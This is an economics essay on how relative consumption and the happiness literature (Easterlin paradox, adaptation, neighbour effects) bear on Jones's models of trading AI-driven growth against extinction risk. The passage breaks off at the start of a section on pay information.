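# Relative consumption, positional goods and the welfare gains from AI-driven growth

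## How economists weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction

Relative consumption is what a person consumes compared with what the people around them consume. Economists have argued for more than a century about how much it matters for wellbeing, mostly in connection with taxes, housing and luxury spending. The argument now also bears on advanced AI. Some economists and AI researchers think the technology could push growth far above anything on record, and many experts warn that it could kill everyone. How much extinction risk a given rise in living standards would justify depends partly on how much better off the rise would make people. If people value their consumption partly by comparison with others', each person gains less from a rise that everyone gets at once than they would from getting the same rise alone.

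*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, published the journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. The model leaves out comparison between people, which makes it a clean starting point.

### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ today to c = c₀e^(gT) at the end. Each year of running also carries a risk δ that humanity dies out, so the probability of surviving the whole run is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, so survivors consume a constant c forever.

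Now consider one more year of AI. If u(c) is the utility a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, the extra year costs a probability δ of losing u(c). What it brings is g percent more consumption, worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should keep going while the gain exceeds the loss, and stop where they are equal:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g / δ

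The quantity v(c) is the value of a life-year, measured in years of average consumption. Jones calls g/δ the benefit-cost ratio of the AI. An AI that produces fast economic growth and is fairly safe has a high ratio, so society runs it until life has become very valuable.

In this simplified model, population size and the rate at which society discounts the future drop out of the equation because they multiply the loss (everyone's future) and the gain (everyone's higher consumption in that future) by the same amount. Someone who cares a great deal about the billions of people yet to be born therefore gets the same answer as someone who doesn't. This changes in Jones's second model, where the world without AI keeps growing at its usual pace. There, putting more weight on the future lowers the risk worth taking for growth alone, because much of that growth would eventually come without AI.

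### The shape of utility

To get numbers out, Jones needs a formula for u(c). He uses a standard family in which a single number, the curvature γ, governs how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ > 1

The first case is log utility. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whether the person starts out poor or rich, and utility has no upper limit. Economists call the whole family of utility functions CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion, because γ also measures how much a person dislikes gambling with a given share of their consumption. With γ above 1, utility cannot rise past a ceiling, ū, however much consumption grows.

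Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without a positive constant ū the formula would make every life worse than death. The constant determines how much better life is than death, and therefore how much would be lost in an extinction.

Jones sets the constant ū using the values that American policy places on life. Estimates of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left imply $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person was about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption, which gives v = 6 today. With today's consumption normalized to 1, ū is 6 for log utility and 7 for γ = 2. When γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth.

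### What the model recommends

Jones assumes that AI raises growth, g, to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He intends this figure to be generous to AI. He tries values of 1 percent and 2 percent a year for the extinction risk, δ, and says they are "completely made up". With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v rises from 6 to 10.

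| Curvature γ | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of life, v, rises with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 therefore requires consumption to grow by a factor of about 55, so the AI would run for 40 years at 10 percent growth, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in that time. With γ = 2 and the same growth rate, risk and initial value of life, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57 percent, so the AI would run for only four and a half years.

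At δ = 2%, the AI should never run, whatever the value of γ, so consumption stays at today's level of 1 and the chance of extinction is zero. This is because g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6. Jones chooses ū so that v is 6 today for every γ, so curvature affects when to stop the AI but not whether to start it. Starting is worthwhile only if 10 percent divided by the yearly risk is more than 6, which means a risk below about 1.7 percent a year.

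Because the threshold is so sharp, the result depends heavily on the inputs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000 and values the remaining life of a 40-year-old at about 180 years of consumption. Spread over the same 40 years, that makes a year of life worth 4.5 times annual consumption rather than 6. Jones does not put 4.5 into the formula himself, but doing so makes the AI with a 2 percent yearly risk worth starting after all. With log utility, it would run for about five years, at a total extinction risk of nearly 10 percent. The risk itself is even less certain. The same paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, but these are guesses about the total risk rather than yearly rates. In *At what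 point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article for general readers from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single, immediate probability of extinction when the AI is adopted. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2 percent to 10 percent. The extinction cutoff, δ*, is the highest one-time probability at which adoption still raises expected welfare. It is 35 percent when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption overnight would raise the cutoffs at γ = 2 and γ = 3 only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because of the ceiling on utility.

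Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than higher consumption does. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life count in the same units as survival, and their value isn't capped as the utility from consumption is. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concludes that growth outweighs extinction risk only with near-log utility or large gains in life expectancy. That slightly overstates the result, since the cutoff is 4.9 percent even without longer lives, but the emphasis is right.

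Jones notes that his model omits some options, such as spending money to make the AI safer or waiting until it is safer. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each individual faces the same odds. Many people find the first much worse, and a model that reflected that view would imply a lower acceptable risk.

### The assumption about other people

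Jones's formula also leaves out comparison with other people, since u depends only on c, a person's own consumption. At γ = 2, someone living on half the average consumption has a v of 2.5, so they would want to run even the 2 percent AI that the average person rejects. In the model, they want this because extra goods are worth more to people who have few of them, not because other people have twice as much.

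Traditional economic models assume that utility depends only on the absolute amount a person consumes. Robert Frank objects to this assumption in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), and much of his work explores the alternative, in which utility also depends on relative consumption. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), he describes a choice between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, you earn $110,000 and others earn $200,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $85,000. You could buy a bigger house and more restaurant meals in the first world, yet a substantial share of people say they would choose the second.

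The idea is much older than Frank. Adam Smith remarked that a day-labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had presumably lived comfortably without linen. In 1899 Thorstein Veblen gave the name "conspicuous consumption" to spending that displays a person's standing. In 1949 James Duesenberry proposed the relative income hypothesis, in which the share of income a family saves depends on its place in its local comparison group and on its own past peak consumption.

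Fred Hirsch coined the term positional good in 1976, and it has since acquired two meanings. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. They go to the richest or best qualified people, and growth does not produce more of them. Frank means goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. By his account, most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Housing is therefore much more positional than holiday time.

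Most economists use Frank's meaning of "positional good", which is the one that bears on the utility function. Hirsch's goods raise a separate problem, because growth can't produce more of them. People value a stretch of seashore for the sea, whatever their neighbours own, and an economy 55 times richer would have no more of it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) similarly argues that positional goods may stay scarce, along with land, attention and care, in a world where AI does most cognitive work. Ruan also criticises models that weigh growth against extinction for counting only consumption, aggregate utility or survival. But the proposed replacement deliberately uses no equations, so it doesn't give an alternative figure for how much risk is worth taking.

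When one person buys more of a positional good, other people's holdings lose some of their value, even though the goods themselves haven't changed. This loss is a positional externality. In Frank's example, some candidates wear expensive tailored suits to a job interview, which makes the others look worse and gives them reason to spend more. Once all the candidates have done so, their chances of getting the job are the same as before, but each has paid for a suit.

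Frank is mainly concerned with waste of this kind, where people buy too much housing and take too little leisure. This waste arises only if goods differ in how positional they are. If every good were equally positional, he notes, there would be no arms race, because the appeal of a bigger house would be matched by the loss of position in everything else. The growth question doesn't depend on this condition, because a general rise in consumption would leave everyone's relative position unchanged even if people compared all goods equally.

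How much this matters depends on the strength of the concern, and there is a standard measure. Write utility as u(c, r), where r is relative consumption, for instance the ratio of one's own consumption to the average, c̄. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, define the degree of positionality as

α = (∂u/∂r · ∂r/∂c) / (∂u/∂c + ∂u/∂r · ∂r/∂c)

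α is the share of a person's gain from one more dollar of consumption that comes from moving up relative to others. Jones assumes that α is 0. If α is 1, only comparison with others counts.

Economists can estimate α, the strength of people's concern for relative consumption, by asking them to choose between imaginary societies. Suppose that someone is indifferent between earning $2,500 a month where the average is $3,000 and earning $2,040 where the average is $2,000. They would give up $460 a month to be slightly above average instead of well below it. Their α is 0.5 if utility rises with c/c̄^α, and 0.46 if it rises with c − αc̄. Alpizar and colleagues asked students in Costa Rica to make choices like these and found a mean of 0.45 for income, though answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence on their own.

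In the ratio version with α = 0.5, doubling everyone's consumption is worth as much to each person as a 41 percent rise that they alone received. The 55-fold rise in Jones's log case is then equivalent to a private rise of about 7.4 times. This does not by itself imply that the acceptable risk of extinction is lower, because the $10 million behind v = 6 reflects what people pay for safety while everyone else's consumption stays the same, and a concern for position would change the meaning of that figure too.

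## Does happiness rise as countries get richer

If relative consumption matters much, it should affect how happy people say they are as their countries grow richer. Pollsters have asked about happiness since the 1940s, and since 1974 economists have compared the answers with economic growth.

The relevant survey questions ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The World Values Survey asks how satisfied people are with their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Gallup World Poll asks them to place themselves on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life. Economists loosely call the answers to such questions "happiness". Questions about mood, such as how often someone felt happy yesterday, measure something else and sometimes give different results.

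### The Easterlin paradox

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin compared about thirty surveys from nineteen countries, taken between 1946 and 1970. Within every country, people with high incomes reported more happiness on average than people with low incomes. But happiness differed less between rich and poor countries than the differences within countries had led him to expect. Only the United States had a long run of surveys. Happiness there rose for some years and then fell back, with "little indication of any net trend up or down", while incomes grew substantially.

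The paradox has changed since then. Larger surveys showed clearly that people in rich countries report more happiness than people in poor ones, and Easterlin made that finding part of the puzzle. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) state the modern version, in which happiness rises with income at any one time, both among and within nations, but the growth rates of happiness and income are not significantly related over the long term. Under this version, happiness can still rise in a growing country, but countries whose incomes grow faster don't gain happiness faster.

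To test this, they fit a straight line through each country's happiness averages to get its yearly change in happiness. They then check whether countries with faster average growth in GDP per person over the same years had larger yearly gains. They used data from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey for 67 countries between 1981 and 2019. The average series ran for 27 years but contained only about five surveys. They also used Gallup data for 123 countries between 2005 and 2019.

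Their preferred estimates leave out the former communist countries whose happiness data begin only after the economic collapse of the 1990s. In the remaining 54 countries of the World Values data, one extra percentage point of annual growth went with an extra 0.001 points of happiness a year (standard error 0.002). In the remaining 96 Gallup countries, the figure was 0.002 (standard error 0.003). Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. They calculate that, at those rates, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years in the first group or 500 in the second to raise happiness by one point.

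Life satisfaction has changed very differently across fast-growing countries. South Korea's income per person grew by 5.7 percent a year between 1982 and 2018, which made it about seven times as rich, and its trend in life satisfaction rose by about one point on the ten-point scale. Nigeria grew slightly faster between 1990 and 2018, and its trend fell by about a point. China grew faster still over the same years, and its trend rose by roughly a tenth of a point. The handbook version of the paper, *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025), explains why no single case can refute the paradox. Happiness can rise for reasons unrelated to income, and GDP rises almost everywhere, so the two will often rise together by coincidence.

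### The evidence that growth does raise happiness

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found that happiness rises with income at similar rates within countries, between countries and over time, and that it does not level off in rich countries. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers repeated the analysis with simpler methods and more data in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (2010).

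The estimates give the difference in life satisfaction, in standard deviations, associated with a one-log-unit increase in income, which means multiplying income by about 2.7. Equal percentage gains in income therefore count equally, as in Jones's log utility. This fits the life satisfaction answers much better than counting every dollar equally.

Within countries, the raw slope is between 0.22 and 0.28, depending on the survey. Sacks and colleagues think this is too low, because a person's income in the month of the survey is a poor guide to what they usually earn. They estimate that only about half of the income differences in a survey are lasting. Correcting for this raises the slope by about 80 percent, to slightly above 0.4, and they settle on a range of 0.3 to 0.5. Between countries, the slope is about 0.3 to 0.4.

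If satisfaction depended only on a person's income relative to the national average, average satisfaction would be no higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Since the within-country and between-country slopes are about the same, Sacks and colleagues conclude that relative income plays "at best a minor role". This conclusion depends on the 80 percent correction being about right. If the within-country slope were 0.5 and the between-country slope 0.3, relative income could still matter considerably. The conclusion also assumes that people compare themselves with their compatriots. If Nigerians compare themselves with Americans, comparison could also produce a satisfaction gap between the two countries.

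Sacks and colleagues also compare changes in satisfaction with changes in log GDP between each pair of the first four rounds of the World Values Survey (1980 to 2004). The slopes range from 0.22 to 0.71. They then revisit nine European countries where Easterlin, using data up to 1989, had found no link between income and satisfaction. With data up to 2007, satisfaction rises with income in eight of the nine, and the relationship is statistically significant in six. The slopes range from −0.25 in Belgium to 0.68 in Ireland.

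Supporters of the paradox often cite Japan, because its income soared after 1958 while its reported happiness seemed flat. Stevenson and Wolfers pointed out that the Japanese survey had changed its questions several times. After adjusting for these changes, they found that happiness had risen about as much as the comparison between countries would predict. Easterlin and O'Connor still present Japan between 1958 and 1987 as a case of rapid growth without any gain in happiness.

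### Why the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about the length of the series. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a series that covers only a recovery will show happiness and income rising together even if neither the recession nor the recovery has a lasting effect. Easterlin and O'Connor object that Sacks and colleagues left out the fifth round of the World Values Survey, although it was available, and so had series of only about a decade for most countries. They also object that the European analysis splits series of up to thirty years into ten-year pieces.

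The critics' results partly support this. Sacks and colleagues report that satisfaction responded more to income over gaps of about five years than over gaps of ten to twenty, and suggest business cycles as one possible reason. The slope was still positive over the longer gaps. Easterlin and O'Connor's results also depend on the length of the series. When they accept Gallup series of ten years instead of twelve, which adds eight countries outside the former communist bloc, the slope rises from 0.002 to 0.005 and becomes significant at the 10 percent level.

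The former communist countries matter just as much. In thirteen of them, the World Values data begin near the bottom of the collapse or later. These countries then grew quickly (5.1 percent a year), and their life satisfaction rose quickly too (0.09 points a year). Rich countries grew at 2.3 percent with almost no change in satisfaction. Adding the thirteen raises the World Values slope from 0.001 to 0.005, and adding 27 transition countries raises the Gallup slope from 0.002 to 0.006. In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin argued that combining short-term recoveries with long-term trends in this way turns a flat line into a rising one.

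Leaving these countries out makes sense because people there were recovering from the loss of guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare as well as income. Easterlin and O'Connor add that, among the thirteen, those that grew faster did not gain satisfaction faster. But leaving them out removes many of the fastest-growing countries in the sample and, in the Gallup data, China.

The newest results haven't settled the matter. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, use Gallup data for more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. Across individuals, one log unit of income goes with 0.4 more points on the ladder, so doubling a person's income adds about 0.3 points. Across countries, the slope is 0.6 without controls. Once they control for social conditions such as health and social support, income has no significant effect in rich countries, either between countries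 or over time. It has a clear effect in poor countries in both comparisons, and the results for middle-income countries are mixed.

The finding for rich countries matters most for Jones's calculation, which starts from American living standards. It's hard to interpret, though, because Oparina and colleagues control for some of the things that growth pays for. If richer countries are happier partly because they can afford better health care, holding health constant leaves some of the benefit of being rich out of the estimate.

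In *The Easterlin Paradox*, a review of the debate published in August, O'Connor (2026) disputes the finding for poor countries, arguing that methods of this kind mostly pick up short-run movements. Looking only at long-run trends, Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant link in 71 less-developed countries, where the estimated slope was smaller than in rich ones. Nigeria's GDP more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but its average life satisfaction fell.

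### How much the trends can tell us

Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates can be converted to test whether the slope differs from what comparisons between people and between countries would predict. This is more useful than asking whether it differs from zero, which is the question both sides discuss. One extra percentage point of growth for one year adds about a hundredth of a log unit to income, so multiplying their slopes by 100 gives points of happiness per log unit. The ranges below are two standard errors either side of the estimate, and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

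| Comparison | Points per log unit of income | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, Gallup (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.4 | |
| Countries, Gallup (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.6 | |
| Trends, World Values, 54 countries | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Trends, World Values, all 67 countries | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Trends, Gallup, 96 countries | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Trends, Gallup, all 123 countries | 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 |

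The Gallup trends are nearly useless for deciding the question. Even without the transition countries, the range includes zero, 0.4 and 0.6, so the data fit both the paradox and the view that growth raises happiness as much as the differences between people would suggest. The World Values series are about twice as long and are stronger evidence. Without the transition countries, their best estimate is only 0.1, and the top of the range is 0.5. This makes it fairly likely that growth raises reported happiness by less than the gap between rich and poor countries would suggest, but it doesn't show that growth has no effect.

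Easterlin and O'Connor treat waiting times of 500 or 1,000 years as evidence that the effect is negligible, and O'Connor notes that even their largest estimate implies about 100 years. But by the same conversion, the slope of 0.4 found between individuals would imply a wait of 250 years, by which time income would be twelve times what it would otherwise have been. The 100-year estimate corresponds to a slope of 1.0, which is steeper than either of the Gallup comparisons in the table. The waits are long mainly because a small change, one percentage point of growth, has to produce a large one, a full point on the ladder.

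### Whether wellbeing levels off at high incomes

A separate debate is about whether money stops mattering to people who already have a lot of it. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton studied about 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People's evaluations of their lives kept rising with the log of income, but their day-to-day emotional wellbeing, measured with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, stopped improving at an income of about $75,000.

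Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year* (2021). He prompted about 33,000 employed Americans on their phones at random moments and collected 1.7 million ratings of how they felt, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their average rating rose steadily with log income, and the slope was about the same above $80,000 as below it.

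Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Their joint paper, *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), traces the disagreement to the yes-or-no questions. Most people answered that they had smiled or enjoyed themselves the day before, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could hardly separate the fairly happy from the very happy. When the three researchers reanalysed Killingsworth's data, they found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, whose happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000. Among everyone else happiness kept rising, and among the happiest 30 percent it rose faster above $100,000.

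This is good evidence that a rich American is usually happier than a moderately well-off one, but very limited evidence of what happens when all Americans become richer. The people in Killingsworth's data live in the same country at the same time, so someone with a higher income can buy more and also has a higher income relative to everyone else. The slope within a single country would look the same whether α was 0 or 0.9. O'Connor similarly criticizes the idea that growth helps countries only up to some income threshold, because it rests almost entirely on comparisons made at one point in time.

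Comparing countries avoids that problem but brings in others. Easterlin thinks people in rich countries are happier because of strong social protection, not because of income itself. North-western Europe industrialised early and was also the first region to build such protection. Countries didn't have to be rich to do this. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars, and Costa Rica adopted similar policies in the 1940s at about $3,000. If Easterlin is right, a country that became 50 times richer without improving its institutions would gain much less happiness than comparisons between countries suggest.

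### Whether people keep using the scale in the same way

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that all of this wrongly treats the answers as measurements, when they only rank people. A respondent who moves from "pretty happy" to "very happy" has become happier, but nobody knows whether that step is as large as the one from "not too happy" to "pretty happy".

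This matters whenever one group's answers are more spread out than another's. Suppose a country becomes richer and more of its people end up at both the top and the bottom of the scale. Its average happiness has risen if the top step represents a huge gain in wellbeing, but fallen if the bottom step represents a huge loss. Bond and Lang show that they could reverse each of nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, by stretching the scale suitably.

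Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply that the reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. They argue that the available evidence suggests people space their answers roughly equally, and in German data they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the factors they examined. People may also change what they mean by a given answer. Someone who rated their life a 7 in 1960 might expect more of a 7 after decades of rising living standards, and so give the same answer even though their life has improved. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), try to correct American data for this by using people's ratings of their past lives as well as their present ones. Their corrected series rises substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, but the correction depends on people accurately remembering how satisfied they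 used to be. O'Connor accepts that people's rising standards could in theory offset gains in their circumstances, but points out that reported happiness has risen over long periods in most countries.

None of these data sets contains anything like the 55-fold rise in Jones's log case. The largest rise in the World Values series is South Korea's, which is sevenfold, or about half as large in log units. Comparisons between countries span a wider range, from under $1,000 to over $32,000 a head in the data that Sacks and colleagues used, but Jones's rise starts from American living standards, near the top of that range.

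## Social comparison and adaptation as two explanations

Economists have two main explanations for why reported happiness might stay flat while a country grows richer. One is social comparison, in which people judge their income against what others have, so a rise that everyone shares leaves them no happier. The other is adaptation, in which people get used to a higher income and the pleasure of it fades. Because both predict flat happiness, researchers can't distinguish them using national trends. They have to look at cases where one person's income changes and other people's doesn't, or the reverse, or where nobody's income changes but people find out what others earn.

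### The same flat line from two causes

Imagine a country where everyone earns $40,000 and incomes grow by 2 percent a year for 35 years, to about $80,000. People rate their happiness from 0 to 10. If only comparison matters, their answers might follow this formula:

happiness = 7 + ln(own income / average income)

Everyone earns the average, so the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and happiness is 7 every year. If only adaptation matters, and people take five years to get used to an income, the formula might be:

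happiness = 6.9 + ln(own income / own income five years ago)

Income is always about 10 percent higher than it was five years earlier, which adds 0.1, so happiness is again 7 every year. The 6.9 was chosen to make the two lines coincide. A pollster who interviewed these people for 35 years would collect identical data in both cases.

The formulas give different results when a change comes on top of the usual growth. The table uses 50 percent changes, which move the logarithm by about 0.4.

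| Event | If only comparison matters | If only adaptation matters |
|---|---|---|
| One person gets a 50 percent raise | 7.4, permanently | 7.4 for five years, then 7 |
| Everyone gets a 50 percent raise | 7 throughout | 7.4 for five years, then 7 |
| A person learns that others earn 50 percent more than they thought | 6.6 from then on | 7 throughout |

Real adaptation would be gradual, and economists usually model it as a habit that builds up from past consumption. People could also adapt and compare themselves with others at the same time, or care about their absolute income as well. Even so, the table gives two tests. A lasting gain from a private raise counts against adaptation, and a loss from news about others counts against the idea that people judge their income only by their own past.

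The formulas also differ on who is happy at any one time. Under comparison, a person with twice the average income is permanently happier than the average person, but under complete adaptation, people who have been rich for years are no happier than people who have been poor for years. Adaptation alone can therefore explain why richer people within a country report more happiness, which is half of Easterlin's paradox, only if the rich have usually had larger recent raises. This is possible, since Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, found that incomes in the richer half of their German sample grew more on average than those in the poorer half.

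### Whether a private gain lasts

Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch asked whether people adapt to income but not to status. If they do, that would explain the paradox. Rich people would be happier because they also have higher status, whose effect on happiness lasts, while the happiness from the extra income that growth gives everyone would fade.

"Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel" uses yearly interviews from 1985 to 2000 in which 7,812 West Germans rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. It relates each rating to the log of the household's after-tax income in that year and in each of the four years before. It compares people only with themselves at other times, and removes anything that affected all respondents in the same year. If people adapt, a person should be less satisfied with a given income after earning it for four years than just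 after rising to it.

The effect of one log unit of income was 0.23 points in the first year. The effects of the four earlier years added up to −0.15, which leaves 0.08. A permanent raise of 50 percent therefore means a gain of about 0.09 points at first and 0.03 after four years, so roughly two-thirds of a small effect disappears.

The study measured status with a score from 1 to 90 that sociologists had built from surveys of how people in about sixty countries rank occupations. Among the self-employed, someone in business services scores 78 and someone running a food store scores 44. The effect of a more prestigious job did not fade. It was 0.16 points per log unit in the first year and 0.24 after four years, though the increase is well within the margin of error.

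These results are evidence against comparison of incomes as much as they are evidence for comparison of status. The estimates leave out changes common to all Germans, so they describe someone whose income rises relative to everyone else's. In the table, comparison predicts a permanent gain for that person, but the German gain mostly went away. The effect of holding a better-regarded job did last, and job status is only loosely related to income (the sample correlation is 0.24).

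The evidence that the effect of income gains disappears completely is weaker than the evidence that it shrinks. The remaining 0.08 isn't statistically different from zero or from a fair-sized effect. When Di Tella and colleagues looked back three years instead of four, which let them use more observations, the effect fell from 0.25 to 0.14 but stayed clearly above zero. They also report that, over five years, a typical difference in status matters as much as 2.85 typical differences in income. That ratio comes from dividing by an income effect close to zero, so it could easily have been much smaller or larger.

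Incomes change a little every year, while job prestige stays the same in 81 percent of year-to-year comparisons, and this alone could make people appear to adapt differently to the two. The researchers simulated data in which people adapted equally to both, and found that the difference in timing did not create a false gap. If the pattern were only an artefact of how incomes move, it should also look much the same in every group, but supporters of left-wing parties adapted to income while supporters of right-wing parties did not. Employees also seemed to adapt while the self-employed kept their gains, though the difference between these two groups was uncertain.

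In *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, Di Tella and MacCulloch find that adaptation occurs mainly among people who are already well off. They combined the German panel with surveys of more than 600,000 people in European countries between 1975 and 2002. Among wealthy Germans and in the richer half of the countries, higher income did not bring lasting gains in happiness, though adaptation could take more than five years. These people matter most for Jones's calculation.

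Lotteries give a cleaner test, because chance decides who becomes richer. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) reported that people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the previous year were about as satisfied as people who hadn't. But the study had only 22 winners, and Easterlin argues that such small-sample evidence is consistent only with incomplete adaptation.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners with similar players who had won little or nothing. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking more than a decade later. Greater satisfaction with their finances seemed to explain most of the difference. The effects on happiness and mental health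 were significantly smaller.

The Swedish lottery winners kept their gain, while the German earners lost most of theirs. One possible reason is that a raise usually brings other changes, such as longer hours, more responsibility or a new job, and a lottery prize does not. A promotion may also change whom people compare themselves with, because they get better-paid colleagues and may move to a richer neighbourhood, while a lottery winner can keep the same colleagues and neighbours. If this is what happened, some of what looks like adaptation in the German data is really comparison with a new set of people. The Swedish study is better evidence on whether money can have a lasting effect, but it can't show what happens when everyone gets richer, because a prize makes the winner richer relative to others as well as richer than before.

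### When other people get richer

The most useful experiment for the question of growth would make a person's neighbours richer without changing that person's own income. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) came close with American survey data. About 10,000 people rated how things were going in their lives, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. Luttmer matched each person to average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants.

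Luttmer predicted each area's earnings from its mix of jobs in 1990 and from what those jobs paid in the rest of the country. Actual local earnings would have been a poor measure, since a well-run town might have both higher pay and happier people. An area with many engineers, for example, has higher predicted earnings when engineers' pay rises in other states, whatever happens to its own government or economy.

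Among people with the same income, those in richer areas were less happy. The effect of neighbours' earnings was −0.21 points per log unit, and that of the household's own income was 0.12. The own-income estimate is too low because reported incomes contain errors and because the calculation also controlled for the value of the person's home. When Luttmer corrected for this using national pay in the couple's occupations, the effect of own income rose to 0.37, and the effect of neighbours' earnings became −0.28. A 10 percent raise for one household would then add about 0.035 points to its happiness, and a 10 percent rise in neighbours' earnings would take away about 0.027. These estimates imply that people would be slightly happier if everyone got the raise, but the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant.

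Luttmer checked whether people with rich neighbours just use the happiness scale differently by looking at questions whose meaning is less likely to shift. People in richer areas worried more often about paying their bills, and couples there argued more about money. People in these areas were no more depressed on average and rated their health no differently. The effect of rich neighbours on happiness went mostly through satisfaction with home, finances and leisure time. Controlling for those three shrank it from −0.28 to −0.06 in the second round of interviews, while controlling for satisfaction with eight other parts of life, including family, health and friendships, only halved it.

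The best sign that comparison causes the effect is that it was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours. It was −0.31 for those who did so at least once a month and −0.12 for those who did so less often, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing more of relatives, colleagues or friends who lived elsewhere made no significant difference. House prices probably don't explain the effect, because high prices should hurt renters and help owners, but it was about the same for both.

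A weak test of whether people get used to richer neighbours compares newer and longer-term residents. The effect was −0.21 for people who had lived in their home for less than seven years and −0.16 for those who had been there longer, and the difference could be chance. If it is real, the effect fades much less than Di Tella and colleagues found for income. The difference could also arise because people who mind their neighbours' wealth move away, leaving only the contented among the long-term residents.

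Every week the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postal code of about 20 households and gives cash and a BMW to people there who bought tickets, so some households in a street win and others don't. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) compared winning codes with codes that had not won. Non-players living next door to winners spent more on cars than non-players in the losing codes. Because the draw is random, a local boom can't explain the difference.

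Six months after the draw, neither the winners nor their neighbours reported being more or less happy than people in other postcodes. This is weak evidence against comparison. The prizes averaged about eight months' income for the winners, and a survey that detected no effect from a windfall that large was probably too small or too crude to detect an effect on neighbours. The car purchases are better evidence that people respond to what their neighbours have, but they show a change in spending rather than a loss of wellbeing.

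### News about other people's pay

Changing what people know about others' incomes gives the sharpest contrast. Nobody becomes richer or poorer, so there is nothing to adapt to.

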